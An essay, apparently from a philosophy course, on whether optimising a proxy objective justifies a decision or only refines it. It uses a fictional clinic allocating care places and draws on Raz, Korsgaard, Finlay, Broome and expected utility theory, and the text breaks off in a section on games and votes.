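# Can optimising a measurable proxy justify a decision, or only refine it?

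## What is a proxy objective, and what would it be to justify a decision?

Optimisation means searching a set of possible decisions for the one that scores best on a stated measure. One branch, linear programming, came to prominence during the Second World War, when American and Soviet mathematicians and economists looked for the best way to run large operations on limited budgets, from wood production to the allocation of air forces (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*). Engineers now use optimisation to train machine-learning models. Banks use it to help choose whom to lend to, hospitals whom to help first, and social media companies what to show people.

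The measure is usually a stand-in for something else. A bank that wants to lend responsibly can calculate the chance of repayment, and a hospital that wants to help the people who need help may use the bills it has on file to estimate need. When a system picks the option with the highest score, having that score may itself be a reason for the decision, or the reason may have to come from the thing the score stands for, with the score only helping to find it.

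### From a purpose to a decision

A clinic has two places on a care programme, in which a nurse regularly telephones patients, checks their medicines and arranges their appointments. Four patients could benefit from a place. The patients and their figures are fictional.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Uncontrolled conditions | Healthy months gained from a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £9,000 | 2 | 1 |
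| B | £7,000 | 1 | 6 |
| C | £5,000 | 4 | 2 |
| D | £3,000 | 3 | 5 |

These four are the decision subjects, the people about whom someone makes the decision.

The clinic starts with a purpose, something like "use the places where they will do good". Nobody can compute that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, gives the ordinary motive for what happens next: the outcomes people want are often hard to measure directly, so designers use proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that takes the place of something that matters but is hard to measure. Predicted cost is a tempting one. The bills are already in the database, and expensive patients are often very ill. (Real programmes have used it, including one whose algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had used fewer services, as *Ethics of AI in Medicine*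 (2024) describes.)

The proxy next becomes a proxy objective, a quantity that a decision procedure has to make as large or as small as possible. "Objective" here does not mean impartial, though the resemblance probably makes the word "optimal" more persuasive. Making a proxy objective takes more choices than it seems to. Someone has to decide to add the patients' costs together and then decide whether a high total is good. The cost figures don't settle the second question, since a clinic looking for its most expensive patients wants a high total, while an insurer choosing customers wants a low one.

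Then come the constraints. A constraint is a condition that rules options out, whatever they score on the objective. The clinic has one: it must fill exactly two places. Let each patient's letter equal 1 if that patient gets a place and 0 if not, and the whole problem fits on a line:

maximise 9,000A + 7,000B + 5,000C + 3,000D, subject to A + B + C + D = 2.

Six pairs of patients satisfy the constraint. Laufer and colleagues call these pairs the feasible set, which is the standard term. The optimum is the pair that scores best on the objective.

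| Pair | Total predicted cost | Total uncontrolled conditions | Total healthy months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **£16,000** | 3 | 7 |
| A and C | £14,000 | 6 | 3 |
| A and D | £12,000 | 5 | 6 |
| B and C | £12,000 | 5 | 8 |
| B and D | £10,000 | 4 | **11** |
| C and D | £8,000 | **7** | 7 |

The clinic picks A and B if it maximises cost, C and D if it maximises need (counted in uncontrolled conditions), and B and D if it maximises benefit (counted in healthy months). The arithmetic is correct in each case. Of the six possible pairs, A and B have the highest cost but the fewest uncontrolled conditions, while B and D would gain the most healthy months but rank fifth on cost. Expensive patients may well be sicker on average across the clinic's whole list, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a positive correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish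 that maximising the proxy will maximise the target.

Adding a constraint can greatly change which option is optimal. Suppose the clinic must give a place to the patient with the most uncontrolled conditions, which leaves only the pairs containing C. Maximising cost now picks A and C, the worst of the six pairs for healthy months, while maximising benefit picks B and C. The rule guarantees C a place but has no bearing on who gets the other one. Laufer and colleagues make the general point that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another.

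The last step is to act on the optimum, which here means a nurse ringing A and B. Whoever takes this step has to assume that the best option in the model is what the clinic should do. Laufer and colleagues count this among the assumptions that every application of optimisation makes, and they add that the method takes the list of options as given and only compares what is on it. Comparing the six pairs therefore won't lead anyone to ask whether the clinic should have paid for a third place, though that is a reasonable question.

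The example is small but realistic. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (DuBard and Jackson, 2018) describes a North Carolina programme for people on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The programme had more than 1.6 million members and could give intensive support to fewer than 1% of them at a time. In its early years it ranked patients largely by signs of high risk, such as very high costs, several chronic conditions or repeated hospital visits. Later it tried to rank them by how much difference a care manager would make. To estimate what each patient in the programme would have cost without it, the analysts used the records of 14,839 patients whom nobody had approached for care management. They then compared each estimate with the patient's actual cost and looked for characteristics that predicted the gap.

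The two rankings differed, much as they do in the clinic. In one group of 337 members with diabetes who were on dialysis, only 38 reached the new threshold for priority. DuBard and Jackson estimate that choosing patients the new way would return two to three times as much per dollar spent as choosing them by emergency visits, hospital stays or a standard risk score.

But that calculation measured the difference in dollars. A patient who would gain six healthy months and cost Medicaid just as much as before would score zero. The new score came close to measuring what the programme was for if the purpose was to save money, but if it was to make people healthier, the score was still a proxy, though a more sophisticated one than the one it replaced.

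The same doubt applies to the clinic's other columns. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. A count of uncontrolled conditions may have little of it, because B's one condition could be worse than all four of C's. Healthy months seem closer to what anybody would care about, but the count leaves out what those months are like and who has already gone without.

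### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the clinic maximises predicted cost, and C asks why she didn't get a place. The clinic can tell her that the program adds up predicted costs and that hers was lower than A's and B's. This is an explanation, an account of how a decision came about. She may understand it and still ask why the clinic should choose people that way. She would then be asking for a justification, an account of why a decision is right or acceptable.

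Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, draw the line with a refused loan. The bank tells the applicant that her income is below the threshold for covering the monthly payments. This is true, and it leaves her free to ask what makes the threshold a fair one. To justify the refusal, the bank has to go further and say, for instance, that the threshold protects borrowers from debts they could not carry, and that it balances this against keeping credit open to people on modest incomes. (European data-protection law, as they observe, deals in explanation and contains no explicit demand for justification.)

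Having an explanation does not guarantee having a justification, or vice versa. Doctors prescribed aspirin for a long time without knowing how it worked, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that they were justified in doing so because trials had shown that it helped.

Calling a justification "acceptable" can mean that the person affected could accept it or that the case for the decision is good. Tajouri and colleagues use the first sense, in which a justification succeeds when that person can endorse the reasons on reflection. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, likewise hold that a medical decision is justifiable to a patient only if it fits the patient's own values and the patient can see that it does. These are claims about what a decision-maker owes to somebody, not about whether the case for the decision is good. A might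 welcome a bad argument for giving A a place, and C might reject a sound argument for leaving C out. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that rejects applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it is supporting the local economy, when its real aim may be to keep poorer people out. The dispute about optimisation is mainly about whether the case for a decision is good, and only secondarily about whether the person affected can accept it.

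Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating reasons, which lead an agent to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they motivate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce obesity in children is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, which would be her motivating reason but would not count in favour of the tax.

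Similarly, when the clinic maximises cost, B gets a place because B is expensive. There is a good normative reason for B to have one, namely six healthy months, but it plays no part in the result.

Normative reasons can also conflict. C's four uncontrolled conditions are a reason to give C a place, even if B's six months count for more. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that each has some weight but can be outweighed.

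*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) separates two questions. The first is why it is right to give money to Doctors Without Borders, and the answer is that people are dying. The second is why the fact that people are dying is a reason to give. The answer to that might be the badness of the consequences, or respect for human dignity. People who disagree completely on the second question can agree on the first. In the clinic, the first question is why to choose B and D, and the answer is that they would gain the most healthy months. The second is why healthy months should count. The answer to this second question is the ground of value, the thing that makes an end worth pursuing.

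In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that such a program can offer no real justification for what it does beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". Many people who run optimisation systems would say that these systems are supposed to maximise the right quantity, and that this answer is informative.

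### Three answers

The boldest claim on their behalf, the sufficiency view, is that an optimum justifies a decision by itself. On this view, the clinic set an objective, A and B came top, and C can ask only for the arithmetic to be checked. The closest view in philosophy is the maximising conception of rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes. It holds that the rational act is the one that best advances the agent's complete set of ends, allowing for probabilities, and that there is no independent standard for judging the ends themselves. The two views differ because an agent's complete set of ends includes much more than a single measured quantity.

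The inheritance view is more cautious, holding that an optimum justifies a decision if its objective is already justified. It depends on transmission, the principle that a reason for an end gives a reason for the means to it. If healthy months are worth pursuing, there is reason to choose B and D as the best means to them. But A and B gain no justification from producing high bills if there is no reason to seek high bills. Requiring a justified objective is meant to block what philosophers call bootstrapping, in which people create reasons by adopting ends they had no reason to adopt.

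On the refinement view, an optimum can refine a choice but can't justify it. Refinement means finding better means to an end, or ranking options more exactly, while taking the end as given. On this view, the clinic justified its choice when it settled on healthy months and on who was eligible. The calculation then refined that choice by showing that B and D would gain eleven months, while B and C would gain eight, which is useful to know but isn't a justification.

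The inheritance and refinement views may differ less than they seem to. On both views, ranking first on cost does not by itself give the clinic any reason to choose A and B. On both, the clinic should choose B and D if it has good grounds for caring about healthy months and nothing else counts against that choice. A defender of refinement can accept that optimising a proxy "justifies" a decision if this means passing on a justification that came from the end, and a defender of inheritance can accept that it "only refines" the decision if the refined choice can still count as justified.

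Defenders of the two views might still disagree about a proxy that is good in general but wrong in a particular case. Suppose the clinic has found, over thousands of patients, that people with more uncontrolled conditions usually gain more from a place, and has sensibly made the count of conditions its objective. Among these four patients, choosing by the count selects C and D, who would gain seven months between them, whereas B and D would gain eleven. A defender of inheritance can say that choosing C and D is justified, since the clinic followed an objective it had good reason to adopt. A defender of refinement will say that the aim was always to gain months, and that following the count led the clinic to the wrong choice. The defender of inheritance could concede that the justification carries over only as far as the count tracks the months. The two views would then be more or less the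 same, differing only over where to use the word "justify".

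## Does the fact that an option is optimal give a reason to choose it?

The sufficiency view, on which an optimum justifies a decision by itself, faces a short argument:

1. An option is optimal when it scores best on an objective, so choosing it is a means to a high score.
2. A means with no merits of its own is worth taking only if there is a reason to want what it leads to.
3. Setting an objective does not create a reason to want a high score on it.
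4. So being optimal gives no reason to choose an option, unless there is already a reason to want a high score.

Step 1 is little more than a definition. Steps 2 and 3 need defending.

### How reasons pass from ends to means

Step 2 relies on reasons transmitting from ends to means. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, calls it uncontroversial that people have reason to take the means to whatever they have ultimate reason to do. Philosophers disagree about the exact rule. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, proposes the facilitative principle. If someone has a reason to do something, and no better reason defeats it, then they have reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the available plans that would help them do it. A woman who needs to be in Oxford has reason to drive, take the train or ask a friend for a lift. Raz calls her reason for being in Oxford the source reason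 and her reason for taking the train a facilitative reason.

The facilitative reason depends on the source reason and on whether the plan would work. Suppose someone has time for only one film and should choose either of two over a third. The third may be good, which is a reason to see it, but in Raz's view there is no reason to buy a ticket for it today. Similarly, a man with strong reasons to visit his grandmother on Easter Island has no reason to buy a plane ticket if all the planes are grounded.

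Under the principle, a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it, whether or not the person is aiming at that end. Raz imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. Feeding her two-year-old is not one of her goals, but she plainly has reason to feed him, and so she has reason to buy food. A would-be murderer has made killing his victim his goal, but this gives him no reason to buy poison, because there was no reason for the killing.

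Likewise, if healthy months are worth gaining, the clinic's staff have reason to choose patients who would gain them, even if the staff have only ever thought about bills.

### The madman and his button

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) has a more dramatic example in support of step 3. A madman wants above all else to start a nuclear war, intends to do so, and knows that pressing a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for it. If he decides to press the button, he could not have chosen a better means, and his intentions and beliefs fit together perfectly, which philosophers call coherence. But most people would say that he has no reason to press it.

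Some philosophers would disagree. On what the encyclopedia calls a desire-based theory, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires, taken as a whole, so the madman ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, he would need to be aiming at something of value to have a reason to press it, and he isn't. A defender of optimisation could adopt the desire-based theory, accept that the madman ought to press the button, and say that wanting a high score is a sufficient reason to choose the option that scores highest.

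This position is consistent, but it doesn't rescue the sufficiency view. If a smoker wants most of all to be healthy but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette, then lighting up is coherent in the narrow sense that it is a means to what he intends. But even on the desire-based theory he ought not to do it, because of everything else he wants. A clinic director who wants her patients to get better, but whose computer searches for high bills, is in much the same position.

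It is still odd to set oneself an end and then ignore the means. Raz describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she must first make an offer, and has no intention of making one. If she is at fault, perhaps her end did give her a reason to make an offer after all.

One reply, developed by the philosopher John Broome, is that rationality only rules out intending to buy the car, believing that this requires an offer, and not intending to make one. She must either make an offer or give up on the car, and nothing yet favours one over the other. If giving up the goal were not an option, a tyrant who intends to stay in power, and believes he can do so only by killing a rival, would be required to intend the killing. On Broome's view, he can instead give up his intention to stay in power. Similarly, a clinic that sets out to maximise cost but is then unwilling to choose A and B can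 become coherent by changing its objective.

Raz thinks this reply concedes too much. If the tyrant has a reason to do one of two things, then he has some reason to do each of them, including the killing. Raz concludes that nobody has a reason to be coherent as such. The woman who won't make an offer is at fault because one of her capacities isn't working properly. The same is true of a poisoner who never gets round to buying the poison, even though everyone is better off as a result. On this account, the ability to find good means is valuable mainly for what people can do with it, which seems true of optimisation software too.

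Adopting an end can matter when several ends are worth having. Nobody has to collect stamps, but someone who does has more reason to buy a rare stamp. Raz's explanation is that everyone has a conditional reason to buy such stamps, and taking up the hobby activates it. *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (White 2018) argues that theories which derive reasons for means entirely from reasons for ends go wrong in such cases, where an agent is permitted to choose any of several options. A clinic might have good grounds both for maximising healthy months and for putting the sickest first. Once it has settled on one, the decision may well give its staff reasons they did not have before. This helps the inheritance view because both objectives were worth adopting, but it gives no support to an objective that was not.

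### Can the instrumental principle stand alone?

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that the requirement to take the means to one's ends cannot be the whole of practical reason, though some philosophers think it is. In her view, this requirement exists only if there are also ends that people are required to have. She distinguishes willing an end from merely wanting it. To will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, and she holds that nobody can do this without regarding the end as good in some way. Someone who gave up an aim whenever they felt a stronger urge would never really will anything, so there would be no commitment for the requirement to apply to.

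Her explanation has weak points. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and they can do so competently or incompetently. Also, a person who ignores the means to one end on one occasion is still an agent.

A simpler argument avoids these difficulties. If the only truth about reasons were that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it, there would be no reasons, because nothing would give us a reason to pursue any end. Even someone who bases reasons on desires has to add the claim that desires give reasons. So anyone who thinks that an option's being optimal gives a reason to choose it needs a view about which ends are worth pursuing, and there are several rival theories of that.

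In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) also denies that maximising is a neutral way of working out how best to serve all of a person's ends, whatever they are. She points out that the instrumental principle doesn't specify what anyone's ends should be, so it can't require people to prefer the greatest total satisfaction to the particular things they want. The two can conflict, since the best total may require someone to suppress a very strong desire. She compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that the sum of everyone's happiness is desirable because each person desires their own. The largest sum may involve sacrificing somebody's happiness, in which case it doesn't include the happiness that person desires.

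The clinic has a reason to help each of the four patients, but it doesn't follow that it has a reason to seek the largest total of healthy months. If it chooses B and D rather than B and C, D gains five months and C loses two. To call this an improvement, the clinic must also believe that one person's months can make up for another's. Many people hold that view and it may be right, but it is a view about what is good, and the clinic had to hold it before adding up the months.

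Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, is more sceptical still, doubting that reason requires people to take the means to their ends at all. He says a real requirement of reason must be one that people could break, and so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He tries out four versions of the means-end requirement.

| Version | What it requires | Finlay's objection |
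|---|---|---|
| 1 | If you want an end, do whatever is a means to it. | Some means are impossible or unknown to you, and you don't need to take all of them. |
| 2 | If you want an end, do what you believe is the necessary means, provided you can. | A man who can get his wife a sapphire ring only by stealing one should drop the idea. |
| 3 | Try to take the necessary means, or stop wanting the end. | Someone who thinks that world peace would require killing half the world need not stop wanting peace. |
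| 4 | If you intend an end, intend what you believe is the necessary means, or stop intending the end. | Nobody can break this rule. |

The last objection comes from Finlay, who thinks that intending an end consists in directing one's efforts at whatever will bring it about. On this view, a man who intends to spot the kitten on a dark floor, and believes he must turn on the light to do so, already intends to turn it on. A smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette has dropped the resolution, even if only for that evening.

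Against this, Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is his only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. Finlay would presumably reply that the man no longer intends to live. This disagreement is hard to settle, because the only evidence that the man still intends to live is Broome's statement that he does.

Finlay's view that efficiency is only one virtue among several matters more here. If reason required people to take the best means, he asks, would that be the most moral, the most beautiful, the easiest or the most likely to succeed? He thinks people are irrational in this way only if they take no adequate means at all, though he concedes in a footnote that it may also be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one for no good reason. The optimum is often unnecessary in this sense. Choosing B and C would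 also gain healthy months, but fewer. So even if there is an instrumental requirement, it may not be a requirement to optimise.

Finlay thinks that people have reasons to take the means to their ends, but he traces these reasons to their desires, so he disagrees deeply with Korsgaard. Still, a high score alone gives no reason to choose an option on either account, because Korsgaard requires the end to be worth having and Finlay requires somebody to want it.

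### Every option is optimal for something

There is also a purely formal problem with treating "optimal" as a reason. Take any set of permitted options and pick one of them, *a*. Now define an objective *f* as follows:

*f*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is *a*, and *f*(*x*) = 0 if *x* is anything else.

An objective that scores option *a* as 1 and every other option as 0 makes *a* optimal, whatever *a* is. For example, *a* could be the choice of patients A and C, who would gain only three healthy months between them, the fewest of any pair. Each of the other five pairs can be made optimal in the same way, and if the objective is 0 everywhere, all six tie for first place. A reason to choose one pair over another has to rest on some difference between them, so being optimal for some objective is not such a reason, because all six pairs have that property.

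Objectives that look natural lead to the same result as one built around the answer. Laufer and colleagues imagine two optimisation problems that are identical except that one has "minimise" where the other has "maximise". Both have optimal solutions, and the two solutions are as far apart as they could be. Maximising healthy months selects B and D, with eleven. Minimising them is no more complicated an objective, and it selects A and C.

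They add that people can fit an objective to a decision they have already made, by narrowing the options and framing the goal to suit it. Suppose the clinic's director has privately decided on A and C. She announces that the clinic will maximise predicted cost, provided that the patient with the most uncontrolled conditions gets a place. The goal and the condition both sound respectable, and together they select A and C. Someone who saw only the model could not tell that she had chosen the patients first. Laufer and colleagues make a similar point about a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth and so buys from a factory with dangerous working conditions. The model leaves out the workers, but only evidence from outside it can show whether the company overlooked them or left them out on purpose.

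The word "optimal" can mislead even when nobody intends it to. When a sports team talks about optimising its draft picks, the context makes the goal clear. But Laufer and colleagues think it is a category error to call something optimal when neither the decision nor the goal is clear. They worry most about areas where people dispute the goals, such as university admissions, criminal sentencing and urban policy.

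A defender of the sufficiency view might reply that the claim was only about the objective the clinic actually set, and that usually only one pair is optimal for it. If the clinic had also published that objective before anyone saw the patients' names, the director could not have played her trick. This is a real advantage, but it comes from sticking to an announced rule. A clinic that announced it would minimise healthy months, and then did so, would have the same advantage.

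The formal point is easy to overstate. Every statement follows from some premise, since it follows from itself. Raz mentions this when he considers whether believing a premise gives someone a reason to believe what it entails. If it did, people would have a reason to believe anything they already believed, which is absurd. Valid arguments are still useful when their premises are good, and optima may likewise be useful when their objectives are good.

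### What an optimum adds once the end is granted

Suppose that healthy months are worth gaining, that they can be added up, and that nothing else matters. Then the calculation has revealed a comparative reason to choose B and D over B and C, which is that B and D give three more healthy months.

Being optimal doesn't seem to be a further reason to choose B and D, on top of the three months. Suppose a fifth patient, E, would gain seven months from a place. B and E would then gain thirteen months between them, so B and D would no longer be optimal. But the reason to prefer B and D to B and C would still be the same three months. "Optimal" seems to be a summary of facts about months, so counting it as an extra reason would count the months twice. The summary is useful because someone making a final decision needs to know that no permitted choice would do better.

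Finding the optimal option can be very hard. With four patients and two places there are six possibilities to check, but with a hundred patients and twenty places there are about 536 billion billion. If the patients' gains add up, we can just rank the patients by gain and take the top twenty. This can fail if the gains interact, for instance because two patients share a house and the nurse could see both in one visit.

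In difficult cases people often use approximation algorithms, which guarantee a score within some factor of the best possible. If the guarantee is 90% and the best group would gain 100 months, the algorithm will find a group that gains at least 90. A clinic with such a guarantee knows roughly how much it might be missing, even though it doesn't know which group is best. Laufer and colleagues warn against calling the solution to a simplified problem "optimal" without saying that the problem was simplified.

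Defenders of optimisation have their strongest argument here. If a clinic settles for eight months of good health when eleven were available at the same price, someone is ill for three months longer than necessary. Saying that the choice was reasonable is a poor excuse if a better one was easy to find. The refinement view can make optimising sound like a minor improvement, when it may determine which patients recover.

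### When the best means is not worth taking

The best means to a good end may not be worth taking. The encyclopedia discusses several cases that challenge simple transmission principles. In one, a man ought to take a job in Alaska. He could fly there, but the flight costs more than he would earn, and a merchant ship would take him for free. He ought not to fly, so it is false that people ought to take any means that would achieve what they ought to do. The flight would presumably be optimal if his objective were to arrive as early as possible.

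Other means can do serious harm. In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, Kiesewetter and Gertken imagine a president with a mild headache. A pill would cure it, and so would launching a nuclear missile that would immediately kill the president and hundreds of thousands of other people. Relieving the headache is a good end, and if the objective is speed of relief, the missile may well outperform the pill.

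Philosophers disagree about whether the president has a tiny reason to launch, which other reasons vastly outweigh, or no reason at all. Mark Schroeder defends the first answer. He suggests that it sounds false only because people don't normally mention reasons that make no difference. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that people readily mention such reasons. For example, it isn't odd to say that there is a reason to save one valuable painting, even when the reason to save a thousand others massively outweighs it. They add that it still seems wrong to say the president has a reason to launch, even after everyone has agreed to count negligible reasons. They regard this as a considerable disadvantage for permissive principles but not a refutation. On either answer the launch is unjustified, so a good objective is not enough to justify a decision.

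Kiesewetter and Gertken find it artificial to redescribe the end as relieving the headache without harming anyone, because every end would then need a long clause excluding ineffective, wasteful and otherwise objectionable means. People who write values into an optimisation problem as constraints face a similar task.

A means may also depend on later steps that won't be taken. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and must accept the commission to do so, but if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought to decline. The best plan for patient D might likewise depend on a year of weekly calls that the clinic knows its nurse won't make. Benjamin Kiesewetter defends the principle that people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do, and so thinks that Procrastinate ought to accept and then write the review. Stephen White argues in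 *Transmission Failures* (2017) that this defence fails, and Kiesewetter has replied in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*.

Some means contribute to an end that would have come about anyway. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve her pain. A second drug would cancel the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would be part of the cause of her relief, but there seems to be no reason to give it, however cheap it is. A care programme would make a similar mistake if it took credit for every healthy month its patients enjoyed, including those they would have had without it.

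The most awkward cases for proxies are those in which a means to a means defeats the original end. Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. One way to bake a loaf is to bake a giant one, but that would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. Kiesewetter and Gertken give a grimmer example. There is reason to make a friend happy, and buying him a present would do that. One way to pay for the present is to steal his money, and one way to steal his money is to kill him.

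If a reason to do something were always a reason to meet its necessary conditions, and so to do anything sufficient to meet them, there would be a reason to do anything. Suppose someone has a reason to visit the dentist. A necessary condition of visiting the dentist is that they either visit the dentist or burn down the surgery. Burning down the surgery is sufficient to meet that condition, so they would have a reason to burn it down.

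Kiesewetter and Gertken avoid the conclusion that there is a reason to commit the murder by letting reasons pass to means only from final ends, which are ends there is reason to pursue for more than what they lead to. Killing the friend is a way to get his money but not to make him happy, so his happiness gives no reason to kill him.

A proxy objective usually sits in the middle of such a chain. The clinic wants healthy months, so it looks for very ill patients, and it looks for them by looking for high bills. If each link passed a reason on to the next, the clinic would also have a reason to order pointless scans, because they raise bills. If reasons come only from the final end, the clinic has no such reason, and the case for choosing A and B rests on the seven months they would gain, not on their £16,000 in bills.

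This also clarifies the case on which the inheritance and refinement views differ. The clinic chose C and D because a count of uncontrolled conditions is usually a good guide to who will benefit. According to the encyclopedia, what people have reason to do may depend on their evidence or on the facts. Someone who pours petrol into a glass, reasonably believing it is gin, has reason to drink it in the first sense but not in the second. If the clinic knew only the counts, it had good reason on its evidence to choose C and D, though the facts favoured B and D. In both senses the reason came from the months, and the count mattered only as evidence of them.

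## Can a measurable quantity be the value itself?

A high score gives a reason to choose an option only if there is already a reason to want a high score. Some scores may meet that condition because they measure the value itself. If the clinic's program counted the thing that makes the clinic's work worthwhile, nobody could object that it was maximising a proxy. This is the strongest argument that optimisation can justify a decision. Its defenders suggest that the value itself could be happiness, utility in the economist's sense, the score in a game or an election, or a measure that a society has openly adopted as its standard.

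### Happiness

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick hold that happiness is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. The value of an act *x* is then a sum over everyone it affects:

V(*x*) = h₁(*x*) + h₂(*x*) + … + hₙ(*x*)

Here h₁(*x*) is the first person's happiness minus their suffering if someone does *x*, and so on for each of the *n* people. The right act is the one with the highest V.

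This is an optimisation problem, and *Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) cites utilitarianism as a view that explicitly links optimisation with ethics.

If utilitarianism is true, "this option produces the most happiness" is a complete justification. The clinic could give C that answer, and her only remaining question would be why happiness is good.

One argument for adding up everyone's happiness starts from prudence. Most people think it unreasonable to ignore a toothache they will have next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why it would be irrational to ignore one's own future desires but not the desires of other people. John Rawls replied that this overlooks the separateness of persons. Someone who puts up with the dentist today benefits later, but if a surgeon kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others, the patient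 gets nothing in return. Utilitarians usually answer that real surgeons who did this would destroy trust in hospitals. Anyone who thinks the killing would be wrong even if nobody ever found out must believe that something besides the total matters.

Utilitarianism may survive that objection, but it doesn't give the clinic a measure of happiness. The clinic can record, say, a patient's answer when a nurse asks how happy she is on a scale from 0 to 10. Two people who answer 7 may not be equally happy, and a third may answer 9 to please the nurse. So even if happiness is the value itself, every available score for it is a proxy. Utilitarians have long distinguished what makes an act right from the best method of deciding what to do, and Sidgwick thought that people might often produce more happiness by following ordinary moral rules than by trying to calculate it.

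### Utility

Economists can assign numbers to outcomes without observing anyone's mental states. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between risky options satisfy certain axioms, then every outcome can be given a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

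| Axiom | In plain words | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them. | Some values may be too different to compare. |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. | Many tiny differences that you can't notice may add up to one that you can. |
| Continuity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. | You might refuse any risk of death for the sake of a small prize. |
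| Independence | If you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. | People often care about certainty for its own sake. |

To see where the numbers come from, let A, B and C be outcomes rather than the clinic's patients. A is full recovery, B is life with a manageable illness, and C is death. The two ends of the scale are arbitrary, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Suppose someone is indifferent between having B for certain and having an operation with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Options between which a person is indifferent have equal expected utility, so:

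u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The step from C up to B is seven tenths of the step from C up to A, whichever scale we use to represent these preferences. This doesn't mean that B is 70% as good as A. With u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 20, the same answer would give u(B) = 76 and represent the same preferences.

Whether utility is worth maximising depends on what the word means. Bentham used it for a real quantity, roughly pleasure or benefit, that gives people reason to prefer one thing to another. In the theorem, utility is a number that represents preferences a person already has. If a woman prefers B to a 60% chance of A, B's utility of 0.7 doesn't explain her preference, because the number is derived from what she prefers. John Broome, in his 1991 essay *Utility*, urged economists to keep the word for this second meaning, because switching between the two meanings makes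 a theorem about preferences look like a discovery about what is good.

Broome also thinks that the axioms can apply to what is better, not only to what people prefer. If they do, there is a function that represents betterness, and it may also measure exactly how good each outcome is. He finds this further claim plausible, but anyone who makes it has to say what makes one outcome better than another before the function can have any values.

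A defender could set goodness aside and say that maximising expected utility just means pursuing one's ends efficiently, whatever they are. Jean Hampton denied this in *The Authority of Reason* (1998), arguing that the axioms of expected utility theory restrict how a person's preferences may fit together, and that the idea of taking effective means to one's ends does not support those restrictions.

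In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, you choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, many of the same people go for the £5 million. The second choice is just the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options. Under independence, the same change to both options shouldn't affect which one you prefer, so no assignment of utilities fits both answers. Yet these people aren't obviously pursuing money badly, since they may just care about avoiding the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this attitude among the challenges to the maximising view, along with being content with an option that is good enough.

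The usual way to rescue the theory is to describe the outcomes more finely. For example, getting nothing after turning down a certain million could be counted as worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. This works, but the same method could make any behaviour fit the theory. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about theories that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Almost anything people do then counts as maximising, so the theory requires nothing of them. Broome concludes that somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes could justify a preference. That judgement about what is worth caring about has to come before the optimisation.

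The clinic also faces the problem of choosing for several people. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences satisfy the axioms, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. This doesn't by itself establish utilitarianism, because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one patient's utilities by ten would represent her preferences equally well and could move her to the front of the queue. The weights have to come from a comparison between people, which their separate preferences can't supply.

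### Goals and votes

In football, the team with more goals has won, even if it played worse. Goals are therefore not a proxy for winning in the way that high medical bills are a proxy for illness. There is no fact about who won beyond the score, although there may be one about who deserved to.

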